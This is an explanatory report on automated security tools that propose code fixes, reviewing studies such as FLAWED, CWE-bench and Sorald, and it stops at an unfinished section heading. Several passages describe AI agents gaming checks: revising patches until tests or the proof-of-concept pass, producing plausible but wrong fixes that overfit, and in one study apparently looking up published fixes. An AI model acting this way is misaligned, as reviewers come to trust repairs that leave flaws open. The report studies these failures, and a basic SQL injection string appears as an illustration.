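# Risks when safety tools propose fixes as well as flag problems

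## What changes when a tool that flags a problem also proposes the fix?

Software security tools search programs for faults that an attacker could use. Many rely on static analysis, which checks a program's code without running it. Each problem a tool reports is called a finding, and it can be real or a false alarm. For most of their history, these tools mostly just reported findings, and a programmer decided whether each one was real and what to change. A growing number now also propose a fix, or patch, which is a specific change to the code, usually for a person to approve.

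Proposing a fix along with a warning does not obviously make software safer. A warning that nobody acts on leaves the flaw open, but a wrong fix can lead a team to mark the problem as solved while it is still there, which a bare warning rarely does. Pilots and doctors face a similar trade-off when an instrument or a diagnostic program recommends an action as well as raising an alarm.

### From a finding to a merged fix

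Suppose an online shop has a page where staff type a customer's name to see that customer's orders. The program pastes the typed name directly into its database query. Anyone who types query code instead of a name can change what the query does, for example making it return every customer's orders. Programmers call this flaw SQL injection, after the language most databases use.

A static-analysis tool such as GitHub's CodeQL can trace the name from the web page to the query and report the line where it enters the query. A tool that only flags problems stops there, and somebody has to decide whether the finding is real. Some tools that propose fixes also take over part of that decision by trying to reproduce the problem. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) advises developers to keep this check separate from the search, because an AI agent that attempts both at once often dismisses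 real vulnerabilities.

The cause of a problem may not be on the line the tool flagged. If the shop builds all its queries in one shared function, other pages have the same flaw and the fix belongs in that function. A programmer who gets only a warning reads the code to find this out, whereas a tool that proposes fixes gathers the code itself. In *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) describe a common method, which takes function names and line numbers from a crash report and extracts the code around them. They note that this method falls short when the failure comes from shared data defined outside those functions.

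A person or a program then has to write the fix. In the simplest system that Xu and colleagues built, a language model receives the crash report, the earlier edit that introduced the flaw and the relevant functions, with an instruction to change as few lines as possible. It returns rewritten functions, which the system applies in a sandbox.

Next, the system tests the patch by compiling the program, replaying a proof-of-concept input (one that triggers the flaw) and running the project's functional tests. If anything fails, it sends the patch and the logs back to the model for another attempt. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes an agent that relies on a different check. It re-runs the CodeQL analysis to see whether the alert has gone, and revises the fix if necessary. Producing a fix typically takes two to four minutes. A programmer who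 gets only a warning has to plan and run all of these checks, or skip them.

Finally, a person sees the result, usually as a pull request, which is a proposed change that someone must accept before it is merged into the code base. GitHub's agent attaches a summary of the fix, the reason it closes the alert and the checks it ran. With a flag-only tool, the pull request comes from a colleague who wrote the change and can answer questions about it. Nobody can merge a repair until someone has understood the flaw well enough to write one. A fixing tool removes that condition, so whether anyone understands the flaw depends on how carefully the reviewer reads.

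### Rule-based and generated fixes

A rule-based fix comes from a fixed template tied to one kind of warning. For the shop, the template might put a placeholder in the query text and pass the customer's name separately. The result is predictable, and an expert needs to review the template only once. But templates suit only some warnings. Johnson, Song and colleagues point out in *Why Don’t Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* that many warnings have no small set of solutions. FindBugs, a tool for Java programs, warns when two method names in a class differ only in capitalisation. A ready-made change is unlikely to satisfy the programmer, who has to decide what the methods should be called.

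A generated fix comes from a language model, working alone or as an agent that can edit, build and test the program. The model can fix a query whose text passes through several files, where no template fits. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* that this freedom also allows more repairs that look right but are wrong. A language model will usually return something, whereas a template that doesn't match the code returns nothing and leaves the programmer with the plain warning.

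Agents with general tools currently seem better at generating fixes than systems built specifically for patching. Xu and colleagues found that Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code, repaired 16 of 19 flaws in Java programs from a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The best specialised system repaired 13, though Claude Code used far more computation.

### How the fix reaches a person

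The oldest way to deliver a fix is a button in the editor. The programmer clicks it and the tool changes the code immediately, which Johnson and colleagues call a quick fix. When they wrote, most tools left people to work out afterwards what the click had done, although a mistake is easier to notice because the programmer is often already working on that code. GitHub's Copilot Autofix divides the work in the same way on GitHub's website, where it generates a single suggestion for an alert and the developer reviews and applies it.

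When an agent proposes a fix in a pull request, it has done the work elsewhere, and the reviewer may start without any context for the code. The change can also be larger, because GitHub lets a team select several alerts for the agent to fix in one pull request. The reviewer can ask for revisions by commenting on the pull request.

With automatic merging, a change takes effect without approval once it passes its checks. Lin and colleagues sort agents into tiers of authority. The tiers run from read-only explanation, through proposing a patch and then editing and running code in a sandbox, to actions that affect shared repositories or deployment. Automatic merging belongs in the top tier, where they want approval gates, action logs and a way to roll changes back. The main vendors describe more cautious arrangements. GitHub's agent opens a draft for review, and OpenAI states in *Daybreak* (2026),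 its announcement of tools for finding and patching flaws, that people control which changes to apply.

### Plausible and correct fixes

A plausible fix passes every check that anyone ran on it, whether or not it is right. A correct fix removes the cause of the problem and leaves the intended behaviour unchanged. Here are two repairs for the shop's query, written in Python:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name.replace(" OR ", "") + "'")
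db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", [name])
```

Suppose the proof-of-concept input is `x' OR '1'='1`. In the original query, it matches orders where the customer is x or where 1 equals 1, which is every order. The first line deletes the word OR from whatever the user types. The input then returns no orders, and a search for Smith still returns Smith's orders. This fix is plausible but close to worthless, because SQL keywords aren't case-sensitive and an attacker can just type `or` instead. The second line sends the name to the database separately from the query text, so the database treats it as a name whatever it contains.

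Re-running a static analysis would probably catch the first line, since the typed name still ends up inside the query text. But GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning* explains that the agent's re-run uses one standard set of CodeQL queries, so it cannot confirm a fix for an alert from a team's custom queries or from the extended security set. GitHub also does not guarantee the quality of fixes for alerts from other companies' tools.

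The distinction affects how to read published success rates. Xu and colleagues count a patch as correct when it stops the crash and passes the functional tests, but these checks show only that the patch is plausible. Their 16 out of 19 is therefore an upper limit on the number of correct fixes. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a similar gap on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. Project maintainers would have rejected many AI-written changes that passed the automated tests.

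### Why tool makers added fixes

Programmers had asked for tools that propose fixes. In 2013 Johnson and colleagues published interviews with 20 developers, 16 professionals at a large company and four graduate students with industry experience, about why people made so little use of static-analysis tools. Nineteen said that many tools didn't give enough information to judge what the problem was, why it mattered and what to do instead. The difficulty they raised most often was missing or poor quick fixes. One participant reasoned that if a tool can identify an error, "you should be able to tell me how to fix it."

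That finding probably overstates the demand somewhat, because the interviewers asked about quick fixes only when a participant had already called them useful, wanted more help from the tool or could not see how to fix a defect. Some participants were wary. One had had to redo automated changes by hand, another worried that a quick fix might change what his code did, and a third preferred to have none. Most of those who suggested a design wanted to preview the change before applying it. The researchers cautioned that quick fixes could make developers hasty and so introduce new defects.

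The other reason was the backlog of unpatched bugs. Google's *Scaling security with AI* (2024) describes how the industry has long struggled to find enough engineering hours to patch bugs as fast as they are found. Google built an experimental pipeline that prompted a language model for fixes, tested them and passed the best to a human reviewer. Two months later, GitHub's *Found means fixed* (2024) introduced automatic fixes for CodeQL alerts, with the aim of getting problems fixed once they are found.

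AI models have since made finding flaws much easier, and the backlog has grown. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for vulnerabilities, and ran its own search of open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that by late May, open-source maintainers had received reports of 530 serious bugs and patched 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic thought it was missing some patches, but it also acknowledged a real shortage of capacity. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) agrees that few bugs have been patched, but calls the data fishy and objects that Anthropic has not released the details. Anthropic says it is withholding them because publishing before users have installed patches would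 help attackers.

### How far fixing tools have spread

By late 2026, proposed fixes had become a standard part of ordinary programming. Copilot Autofix is on by default in every repository that uses CodeQL, and GitHub offers it to all public repositories. Smith's *GitHub Brings AI Security Scanning to Pull Requests CodeQL Can’t Cover* (2026) reported that the agent version, in preview in July, was generally available by October. Jiang's *Introducing Agentic Autofix for code and dependencies* (2026) announced a counterpart for Microsoft's Azure DevOps the same month. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026) extends suggested fixes to languages that CodeQL does not cover. By June, OpenAI's scanning and patching tool, Codex Security, had covered more than 30,000 code bases. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and automated checks had judged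 over 500,000 fixed. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 41 open-source projects, 858 findings, 263 patches and 143 patches that maintainers accepted. Anthropic's Claude Security, which also proposes fixes, helped customers patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 organisations to a programme in which many partners already used the model to write patches. These are the companies' own counts of activity, and they do not measure how many of the fixes were correct.

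### The benefit and the risks

Proposing a fix along with the warning gets more problems repaired, and sooner. The shop's injection flaw is more likely to be repaired if it comes with a usable fix than if it is one entry in a list of a thousand warnings.

One risk is that the proposed fix introduces new errors. OpenSSF warns that AI patches frequently treat a symptom instead of the root cause, break neighbouring features, or subtly weaken security. A tool that produces thousands of fixes can spread these mistakes widely.

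Another risk is rubber-stamping, which means approving a proposed fix without a check that could have found it wrong. It is a likely form of automation bias, the habit of relying on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. The shop's programmer may see a tidy change, a clear explanation and passing tests, and accept the line that deletes OR.

Accountability may also shift. If the orders leak after that approval, the programmer will have approved a change that they did not write and perhaps did not understand, while the tool's maker can point out that a person approved it. Open-source maintainers already face a milder version of this problem. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes how the person who submits an easily made report or fix may get the credit while the maintainer is left with the upkeep.

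None of these risks alone shows that tools should not propose fixes, because people also write wrong fixes and leave many warnings unaddressed. A tool could be wrong fairly often and still reduce the number of open flaws, provided that reviewers catch enough of its bad fixes and the ones they miss do not introduce worse flaws than they were meant to fix.

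## How often is a proposed fix wrong, and do people do better?

Published failure rates for proposed fixes range from under 1% to over 70%. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers counted, though some tools are also better than others. A fix can leave the flaw in place, add a new one or break something that used to work, and many studies measure only one or two of these failures. Researchers have published fewer error rates for human programmers.

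### The FLAWED study

1Password, which makes a password manager, reported the highest failure rate. In August 2026 its new research team, Off-by-1 Labs, published *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet). FLAWED is short for "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects". The team asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, using the models through the companies' access programmes for security work.

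The six flaws were in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging software Apache ActiveMQ, the programming library Spring AI and Google's command-line assistant Gemini CLI. Their severity scores averaged 9.1 on the industry's ten-point scale. The team chose hard cases, in which the project's own repair had involved several files, functions or routes through the program, so the results don't apply to flaws that a programmer can fix by changing one line.

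All six flaws became public between late March and mid-May 2026. Keith Hoodlet, one of the three researchers, explained the choice of recent flaws in an interview with Bressers (2026), *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*. Earlier studies often used flaws that were six to eighteen months old. By then the published fix has usually entered the models' training data, so a model can succeed by reproducing it.

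Each model made 540 attempts at each flaw, 20 for every combination of three ways of working and nine prompts. The model either had one try, could revise its patch using a validator's results, or could explore the code freely. The prompts differed in style, in detail and in whether their information was correct. Of the 6,480 total attempts, the researchers excluded 400 in which the model appeared to have searched for the published fix, leaving 6,080.

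1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Outcome of the attempt | Share of 6,080 |
|---|---|
| Removed the flaw and left other behaviour unchanged | 26.0% |
| Removed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Most of the failures in the last row were patches that didn't fix the flaw. According to *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証* (山下, 2026), an article on the Japanese site ITmedia, 51.5% of the patches left the original flaw open and 4.5% added a new vulnerability, with some doing both. A team that merged one of these patches at random would have had about an even chance of marking the flaw as solved while it was still there.

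The patches in the middle row closed the hole but created problems for users. Some rejected valid input as well as malicious input. Others replaced a list of permitted values with a list of forbidden ones, which lets through anything the list's author did not think of. A company under attack might accept such a patch for a week, but a maintainer responsible for the code long term probably would not.

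Even some of the successful patches were weak. 1Password found that more than a third of the patches in the first two rows blocked the route to the dangerous code but left that code in place. Spring AI, for example, passed users' text to a component that could run it as code. The proper repair was to replace that component with a restricted one, but both models often neutralised certain characters in the text instead. Much like deleting the word OR from the online shop's query, this stops the attack that the model was shown but may not stop others.

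The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the researchers supplied only carefully checked guidance about the flaw and its repair, and fell to 15% when the prompt contained wrong information about either the cause or the repair. Prompts that suggested a plausible but mistaken repair had the lowest clean-fix rate, at 7.4%, compared with 24.7% for prompts with no advice on the repair (山下). Models sometimes followed the mistaken advice even after their own tools returned information that contradicted it.

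A tool that both diagnoses and repairs is exposed to this problem because it bases the repair on its own diagnosis. If the diagnosis is wrong, the patch will often be wrong too, and the explanation given to the reviewer will contain the same error.

Each attempt, including validation, cost an average of $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude, so at a 26% success rate a clean fix costs roughly ten dollars in model use. Working out which patches are clean is harder. Mierczuk and colleagues argue, in a passage quoted by Wheeler, in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, that a person who understands a complex flaw well enough to judge a patch usually understands it well enough to write one. If so, a reviewer who has to reject three patches for each one accepted may save no time. The argument is weaker for simple flaws, where a reviewer can quickly see what the change does.

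All 6,080 patches address the same six flaws, and the clean-fix rate varied considerably from one flaw to another. The patches are good evidence of how two models handled those six, but a different six could have given a quite different average. The large number of patches can therefore make the average seem more precise than it is as an estimate for complex vulnerabilities in general.

### The dispute over its figures

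Some critics of FLAWED thought its task was unfairly hard for the models, while others thought its grading was too lenient.

In flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, Davi Ottenheimer criticizes how the patches were graded. The model that wrote a patch graded it in a fresh session, the other model under test graded it too, and the researchers averaged the two grades. Ottenheimer points out that, according to the researchers' own paper, the automated grade matched their judgement only 65.9% of the time.

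For the Linux flaw, the graders treated the kernel maintainers' repair as the model answer, but that repair contained an off-by-one error, in which a program counts one too many or one too few. The maintainers corrected it in their next change, which the graders did not have. Of 783 patches for this flaw, 248 contained the same error, and the graders flagged 24 of them. The researchers found the 248 by comparing the code with the corrected repair, so this count does not depend on the graders. In Chrome, around 40% of the patches that took the right general approach moved the flaw elsewhere in the code instead of removing it, and the graders passed many of these.

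Ottenheimer concludes that the report is false, accuses 1Password of disinformation and promises to file a legal complaint. The post is hostile, and much of it concerns the company's politics, but its evidence about grading is specific, and anyone with the published patches can repeat the kernel comparison. That evidence gives little support to the view that 26% is too low, because the graders' known mistakes on these two flaws made the models look better than they were.

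The complaint about the task comes from Trail of Bits, a security firm that reviewed the study in September. According to Wheeler, the firm found that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix and that some forbade testing. The researchers also used the models' default reasoning settings, which control how much work a model does before answering, although higher ones were available. These are sensible objections to treating 26% as a measure of what the models can do. A team that wants a good patch would normally let the agent run the tests.

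It is hard to say how much the misleading prompts lowered the average. 1Password's figures suggest the effect was small, because even prompts with correct guidance had a fix rate of only 31%. But flyingpenguin, citing the August paper, puts that rate at 65.0%. Both sources give about 15% for wrong guidance, so they may be counting different prompts or outcomes for correct guidance. If the higher figure is right for a well-informed model, the misleading prompts explain most of the poor result. Neither figure isolates the effect of the ban on testing.

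After excluding cases in which the model seemed to have used the published fix, Trail of Bits calculated that 2,634 of 3,067 patches, or 86%, blocked the exploit the researchers had supplied. This is a much easier test. The line that deletes OR from the shop's query would pass it, and so would a patch that switched off the search page. As Wheeler notes, the firm warned that blocking an exploit is not a full repair and that 86% is far too generous as a success rate. The figure also covers only about half as many patches as 1Password's analysis, so the different standards of success do not fully explain the gap between 86% and 26%.

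*FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) criticizes the quality of the FLAWED paper, which contains arithmetic errors and a diagram that lacks the markings its caption describes. Its 19 references are mostly company blog posts, although it claims very little earlier work exists, and the "peer review" it mentions came from three people in the industry. None of this changes the counts, but it suggests that nobody checked the paper very carefully before it reached the press.

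The people in this dispute have interests in its outcome. 1Password used FLAWED to launch its research team. Trail of Bits is OpenAI's partner in a programme to repair open-source software, and Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported hundreds of bugs discovered and 64 pull requests after the first week. FLAWED criticises two patches from that programme in a case study. Hussain reports that all three of FLAWED's researchers came to 1Password from Trail of Bits, where Hussain also used to work.

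1Password published all 6,480 patches, including the ones it had excluded, and asked for criticism. It defends the original conditions as constraints that developers plausibly face, but accepts that they may have limited what the models could produce. It updated the paper on 26 October, and Hoodlet did not help write the changes. The titles of the revised paper and the company's web page both refer to "complex, novel vulnerabilities". flyingpenguin had complained that "complex" was missing from the web page's title. The headline result is still 26.0%, according to 山下's December account of the revised paper.

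FLAWED seems to be good evidence that two leading models of mid-2026 often failed at complicated repairs, and failed more often when given a wrong diagnosis. Its 26% figure depends too much on the mix of prompts and on unreliable graders to serve as a general error rate.

### Results for newer models

More recent models have done better, though on a different test. In November, *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) reported results for eleven AI agents on 250 tasks. The researchers planted new vulnerabilities in real open-source projects and asked each agent to audit and repair the code. The agent was given a description of the system and of the attacks it should withstand, but was not told what kind of flaw to look for, where it was or how many places it affected. This is harder than the task in FLAWED, where the models were told which vulnerability to fix.

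An attempt scores 1 if it blocks the researchers' exploits and the project's functional tests still succeed, and 0 otherwise. Agents had an hour per attempt and no internet access, so they could not look up a published fix. The researchers invented the flaws, so models also had no published fix to remember, at least for the 150 tasks that the researchers have kept private.

Each agent tried every task four times, and the researchers report two rates. Pass@1 is the share of all attempts that pass, which estimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@4 is the share of tasks on which at least one of the four attempts passes. A task that an agent solves once in four tries counts as a quarter of a success in pass@1 and a full success in pass@4.

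| Agent's model | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |
| GLM 5.3 (lowest of the eleven) | 42.0% | 63.6% | $0.58 |

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 79% of tasks at least once in four attempts. If its chance of success were 67% on every task, that figure would be nearly 99%, so its failures cluster on particular tasks. It passed all four attempts on 132 tasks, none on 52, and some on the other 66, which are the only tasks where trying again helps.

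Pass@4 is also of limited use to someone repairing a real flaw. In the benchmark, a hand-checked program identifies the attempt that worked. A maintainer with four different patches has no such program, and FLAWED's results suggest that asking another model to identify the working patch is unreliable. Pass@1 is more relevant for a tool that offers one fix to one reviewer.

The best agent failed a third of its attempts, but an attempt can fail without producing a wrong fix. The agent may never find the flaw, or the model's provider may refuse the request because it looks like hacking. The benchmark scores both an overlooked flaw and a bad patch as 0, although only the bad patch risks false assurance. Some patches that pass may also be wrong, because a pass shows only that the patch is plausible. The checks were stricter than most, though, as the researchers reviewed them by hand and added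 attack variants to catch incomplete repairs.

Results also depended heavily on the kind of flaw. The best agent's pass rate was 79.5% for faults in cryptography and the handling of secrets, but only 59.8% for faults in logins and sessions. The leading agents had similar overall scores but different strengths, and three of them together solved 226 tasks, compared with 198 for the best one alone. Twenty tasks were not solved by any agent.

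Rapid progress probably explains some of the contrast with FLAWED, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are later models from the same two companies. But the agents in CWE-bench also worked at a high reasoning setting, received no misleading advice and faced a broad range of flaws, whereas 1Password had picked six for their difficulty. Results were weaker on PatchBench, another benchmark from the autumn, which tests flaws in C and C++ programs. Its best agent solved only 59% of the tasks.

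### Side effects of rule-based fixes

Rule-based fixes are more predictable than generated ones for the warnings they target, but this is less true of their effects on the surrounding code. In *On the need to perform comprehensive evaluations of automated program repair benchmarks*, Liyanage, Licorish and colleagues (2025) tested Sorald, a tool that repairs 30 kinds of warning that the static-analysis program SonarQube gives for Java code. They ran it on 2,393 pieces of code from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, which contained 3,529 such warnings.

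Sorald cleared 3,423 of them, or 97.0%. Most evaluations would have stopped there, but the researchers reran SonarQube with 673 rules instead of 30 and compared the results before and after the repairs. They counted 2,120 new faults, of which 32 were bugs and 2,088 were code smells (untidy or hard-to-maintain code). None were security vulnerabilities.

These numbers somewhat overstate the problem. The researchers used an automated method to decide which faults were new, and when they checked a sample of 326 by hand, 76 were false positives. If the sample is typical, the real total is closer to 1,600. Many of the code smells were trivial, such as a brace on the wrong line. The bugs were more serious. In one, Sorald created a lock to stop two parts of a program from interfering with each other, but declared it in a way that could still let them interfere.

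The researchers also generated 8,274 unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code. They discarded the few that failed on the original code and ran the other 8,212 on the repaired code, where 1,962 (24%) failed. But 1,694 of these failures have the same cause. SonarQube recommends preventing other code from creating copies of a class that contains only shared helper functions. Sorald does this by making the class's constructor private, so any test that tried to create a copy failed. The rule is meant to block copies of true helper classes, so many of these failures may be harmless.

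The remaining failures are harder to excuse. Sixty-one files no longer compiled, which caused 189 tests to fail. In some of those files Sorald had deleted a variable that other lines still used, and in others it had made a value permanent that the program needed to change later. Another 78 tests failed because the code now behaved differently, and a few calculations gave wrong answers. Sometimes Sorald had cleared a warning by removing the code altogether, which SonarQube counts as a success because there is no code left to warn about.

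An expert who reviewed the template for private constructors would probably have approved it, but it causes problems when the tool applies it to a class that other classes extend, which the template cannot detect. Liyanage and colleagues add that Sorald also acts on SonarQube's false alarms, so it can introduce faults into code that was fine. A false alarm without a fix only takes up some of a programmer's time. Code from Stack Overflow is messier than most professional code and is often missing the code around it, so the tool might do better inside a complete project.

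### How often people get it wrong

None of these numbers means much without a human rate to compare them with. FLAWED doesn't provide one, as flyingpenguin fairly points out. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) come closer by comparing patches from AI models with patches from human developers for the same problems. They used SWE-bench, whose 21,294 issues come from popular Python projects, and looked only at whether each patch introduced a new vulnerability.

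The researchers ran three static-analysis tools on the files before and after each patch. They kept a file only if at least two of the tools reported something new in it, and one researcher then inspected each remaining report by hand. For patches by the model Llama 3.3, the two-tool requirement reduced 1,440 reports to 185, of which 135 proved to be real vulnerabilities. For the developers' patches, it reduced 1,398 reports to 17, of which 12 were real.

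Llama 3.3 introduced about eleven times as many confirmed vulnerabilities as the developers did. One issue was a request for stronger protection of stored passwords. The model wrote a new scheme based on a fast, general-purpose function, which makes passwords easier to guess. The project already had a purpose-built one that the model could have upgraded. The model then added a check that used an even weaker function. Sajadi and colleagues point out that functional tests are unlikely to catch such a change, because users with the right password can still log in.

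The researchers also ran GPT-5.4 nano, a newer, small commercial model, on a subset of 2,294 issues. It introduced three vulnerabilities there, compared with two for the developers and nine for Llama 3.3. This suggests that the elevenfold gap was partly due to which model they tested. However, the counts are so low that one more case either way would change the comparison, so the result doesn't show that the newer model matches people.

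Sajadi and colleagues also checked the published patches of four AI agents on this subset. Three introduced two to four vulnerabilities each. The fourth, OpenHands, introduced 44, but 35 of those came from sweeping changes it made for just three issues. One of its patches had more than 500,000 lines. Most reviewers would immediately reject a patch of that size, so the total of 44 overstates the danger OpenHands would pose in practice.

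The comparison favours people in one important respect. The developers' patches were the final versions merged into their projects, usually the best that author and reviewers could manage together, while the models' patches were drafts that no person had revised. The researchers did this on purpose, to measure the tools without human help. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the developers' first drafts contained.

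The models also had an advantage. The two that worked without an agent received the exact files that the developers had changed, so they didn't have to find the right place in the code. The fixes had also been public for some time, so the models may have remembered them, a problem that Hoodlet described.

New vulnerabilities were rare in both human and machine patches. Llama 3.3 introduced at least one in 131 of the 21,294 issues, or 0.6%, and the developers did so in 12, or 0.06%. The true rates must be higher, because the filter discards any flaw that only one tool detects, and no tool detects everything. Still, the four agents solved only between 22% and 34% of the issues in this subset, so they left a problem unsolved far more often than they introduced a vulnerability.

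The argument over FLAWED turned up two human mistakes in security fixes. One was the kernel maintainers' off-by-one error. In the other, the maintainers of freenginx, a web server, declined a patch from Trail of Bits and wrote their own, which let any visitor crash the program. flyingpenguin concludes that people scored zero out of two. That score is more a debating point than a measurement, since these cases came to light because something had gone wrong. People have made worse mistakes, as when a Debian maintainer silenced a tool's warning and left the encryption software OpenSSL producing guessable keys.

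People and models can fail in the same way. In the kernel comparison, about a third of the AI patches had the same off-by-one error as the maintainers' first repair, though the maintainers corrected theirs in the next change. A project has a good chance of catching such an error when the developers who wrote the fix remain responsible for the code, whereas an AI agent has usually finished its work by the time anyone notices.

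### Why the rates cannot be combined

The table below shows why averaging these results into one error rate for machines and another for people would mean very little.

| Study | Author of the fixes | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mierczuk and colleagues | Two AI models | An attempt that is not a clean fix | 74.0% |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | Best AI agent | An attempt that misses the flaw, leaves it exploitable or breaks a test | 32.9% |
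| Liyanage and colleagues | Rule-based tool | A test that passed before the repair and fails after it | 23.9% |
| Sajadi and colleagues | Llama 3.3 | An issue whose patch adds a confirmed vulnerability | 0.6% |
| Sajadi and colleagues | Human developers | An issue whose patch adds a confirmed vulnerability | 0.06% |

The rates are shares of attempts, unit tests and reported issues, which are not interchangeable. A single bad repair can fail one test or fifty, for example. The definitions of failure also barely overlap. A patch that does nothing would count as a failure in FLAWED, because the flaw is still there, but not in the study by Sajadi and colleagues, because the patch adds no new vulnerability. It would also pass all of Sorald's unit tests.

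The problems also varied widely in difficulty. 1Password looked for flaws that were complicated to repair, while almost half of the warnings Sorald handled were about constructors in helper classes. Most SWE-bench issues have nothing to do with security. A team can't use any of these figures to predict how often a tool will be wrong on the team's own code, but it could try the tool on flaws it has already repaired and compare the results with its own fixes. 1Password has released its software for this purpose.

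To compare programmers and models directly, researchers would have to give both the same new flaws and the same information, then judge both sets of patches before anyone had reviewed them. Sajadi and colleagues only partly met the first condition, because the developers had solved the issues long before, with access to the whole project.

Comparisons within a single study are more dependable, and two studies had similar results. Sajadi and colleagues found that AI patches were more likely to contain a vulnerability when they changed more files. Most of the vulnerabilities in Llama 3.3's patches also came from bug reports that lacked code examples, a description of the correct behaviour or steps to reproduce the problem. In FLAWED, the models also struggled with repairs that spread across the code, and did worse when they were given the wrong cause. A proposed fix is therefore most likely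 to be wrong when the change is large and the report behind it is poor, which is also when a reviewer will find it hardest to check.

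## Why do wrong fixes pass the tests meant to catch them?

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A project's tests therefore specify the right behaviour only for inputs that somebody thought of. A programmer fixing a fault usually knows more than the tests contain, such as what the feature is for. A repair tool looks for a change that makes the tests pass, and many changes can do that, including wrong ones.

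Researchers call this overfitting, because the change fits the tests better than the problem. For example, the line that deletes OR from the online shop's query is overfitted to the one attack the shop tried.

Security fixes are especially prone to overfitting. A project's existing tests normally passed while the flaw was still in the code, so they can show that a fix has broken something else but reveal little about whether the flaw is gone. Checking that depends on the proof-of-concept input, which is usually a single example of an attack. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) point out in *P2Patch* that repair systems often use this example twice, first to build the patch and then to judge it. An agent that keeps revising until the example stops working will end with a patch that passes, unless it gives up.

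A patch can also pass by accident. If it breaks the program so badly that the test cannot run, the crash doesn't appear, and a script that checks only for the crash will record a success. The system that Iranmanesh and colleagues built records such a run as inconclusive.

Re-running a static analysis, as GitHub's agent does, avoids depending on one input. But Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair*, a survey of the field, that this kind of check often misses remaining flaws, partly because the analysers' rules are limited.

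### Overfitting before language models

Early repair tools tried many small edits to a program and kept one that passed the tests. In 2015 Edward Smith and colleagues showed that such patches could fail tests the tool had not used. The same year, Qi and colleagues checked whether patches from three repair techniques were really correct. According to *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019), between 92% and 98% of those patches were overfitted.

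*Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) describes an attempt to prevent wrong fixes by automatically generating more tests for 224 bugs in Java programs. The extra tests sometimes changed the patch that a tool produced, but they didn't turn wrong patches into right ones. A computer can easily generate thousands of new inputs, but somebody still has to know the right output for each.

Unlike the early tools, language models can use the bug report and were trained on a lot of similar code, so their first attempt is often sensible. But an agent that revises its patch until the checks pass is still optimizing for those checks, and a wrong fix can pass them.

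### A PHP fix that replaces a crash with an error

In the programming language PHP, the function `range()` lists the values between two end points. For example, `range(1, 3)` gives 1, 2 and 3, and `range('A', 'E')` gives the letters A to E. Because programs often receive numbers as text, PHP treats both end points as numbers if one is a digit in quotation marks, as PHP's *Define proper semantics for range() function* explains. The call `range(9.9, '0')` should therefore count down from 9.9 in steps of 1.

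Before version 8.3.3, this call could crash PHP. The release notes, which Linux Compatible reproduces, list the bug as GH-13094. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, trace it to a shortcut in the code. PHP gives each type of value an internal number. To decide whether both end points were strings, the function added their type numbers and compared the sum with twice the number for a string:

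```
if type(start) + type(end) < 2 * STRING:
    treat both end points as numbers
else:
    treat both end points as strings
```

The sum is unreliable because a high type number for one end point can offset a low one for the other. In this case, the function mistook both end points for strings, then crashed when it tried to read a number as text.

PHP's maintainers replaced the sum with a direct check for end points that are not strings. Le and colleagues compare this with a more defensive fix, which keeps the sum and adds a check just before the function reads the text. With this check, the function raises an error if either end point is not a string.

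| Check | Maintainers' fix | Defensive fix |
|---|---|---|
| The crash stops | Yes | Yes |
| PHP's existing tests pass | Yes | Yes |
| `range(9.9, '0')` returns the right list | Yes | No, it raises an error |

The last row is a developer's test, which the maintainers added with their fix. Without it, the two fixes look equally good, but a website that relies on this call would work only with the maintainers' fix.

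Le and colleagues give the crashing call as `range(9.9, [])`, which has an empty array as one end point. This is probably a mistake, because the release notes name `range(9.9, '0')`, and PHP's notes on version 8.3 list arrays as invalid end points that produce an error. If so, the proof-of-concept input and the developer's test run the same call, but the proof of concept only shows whether PHP crashes, while the developer's test also checks that the result is correct.

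### An mruby fix in the wrong place

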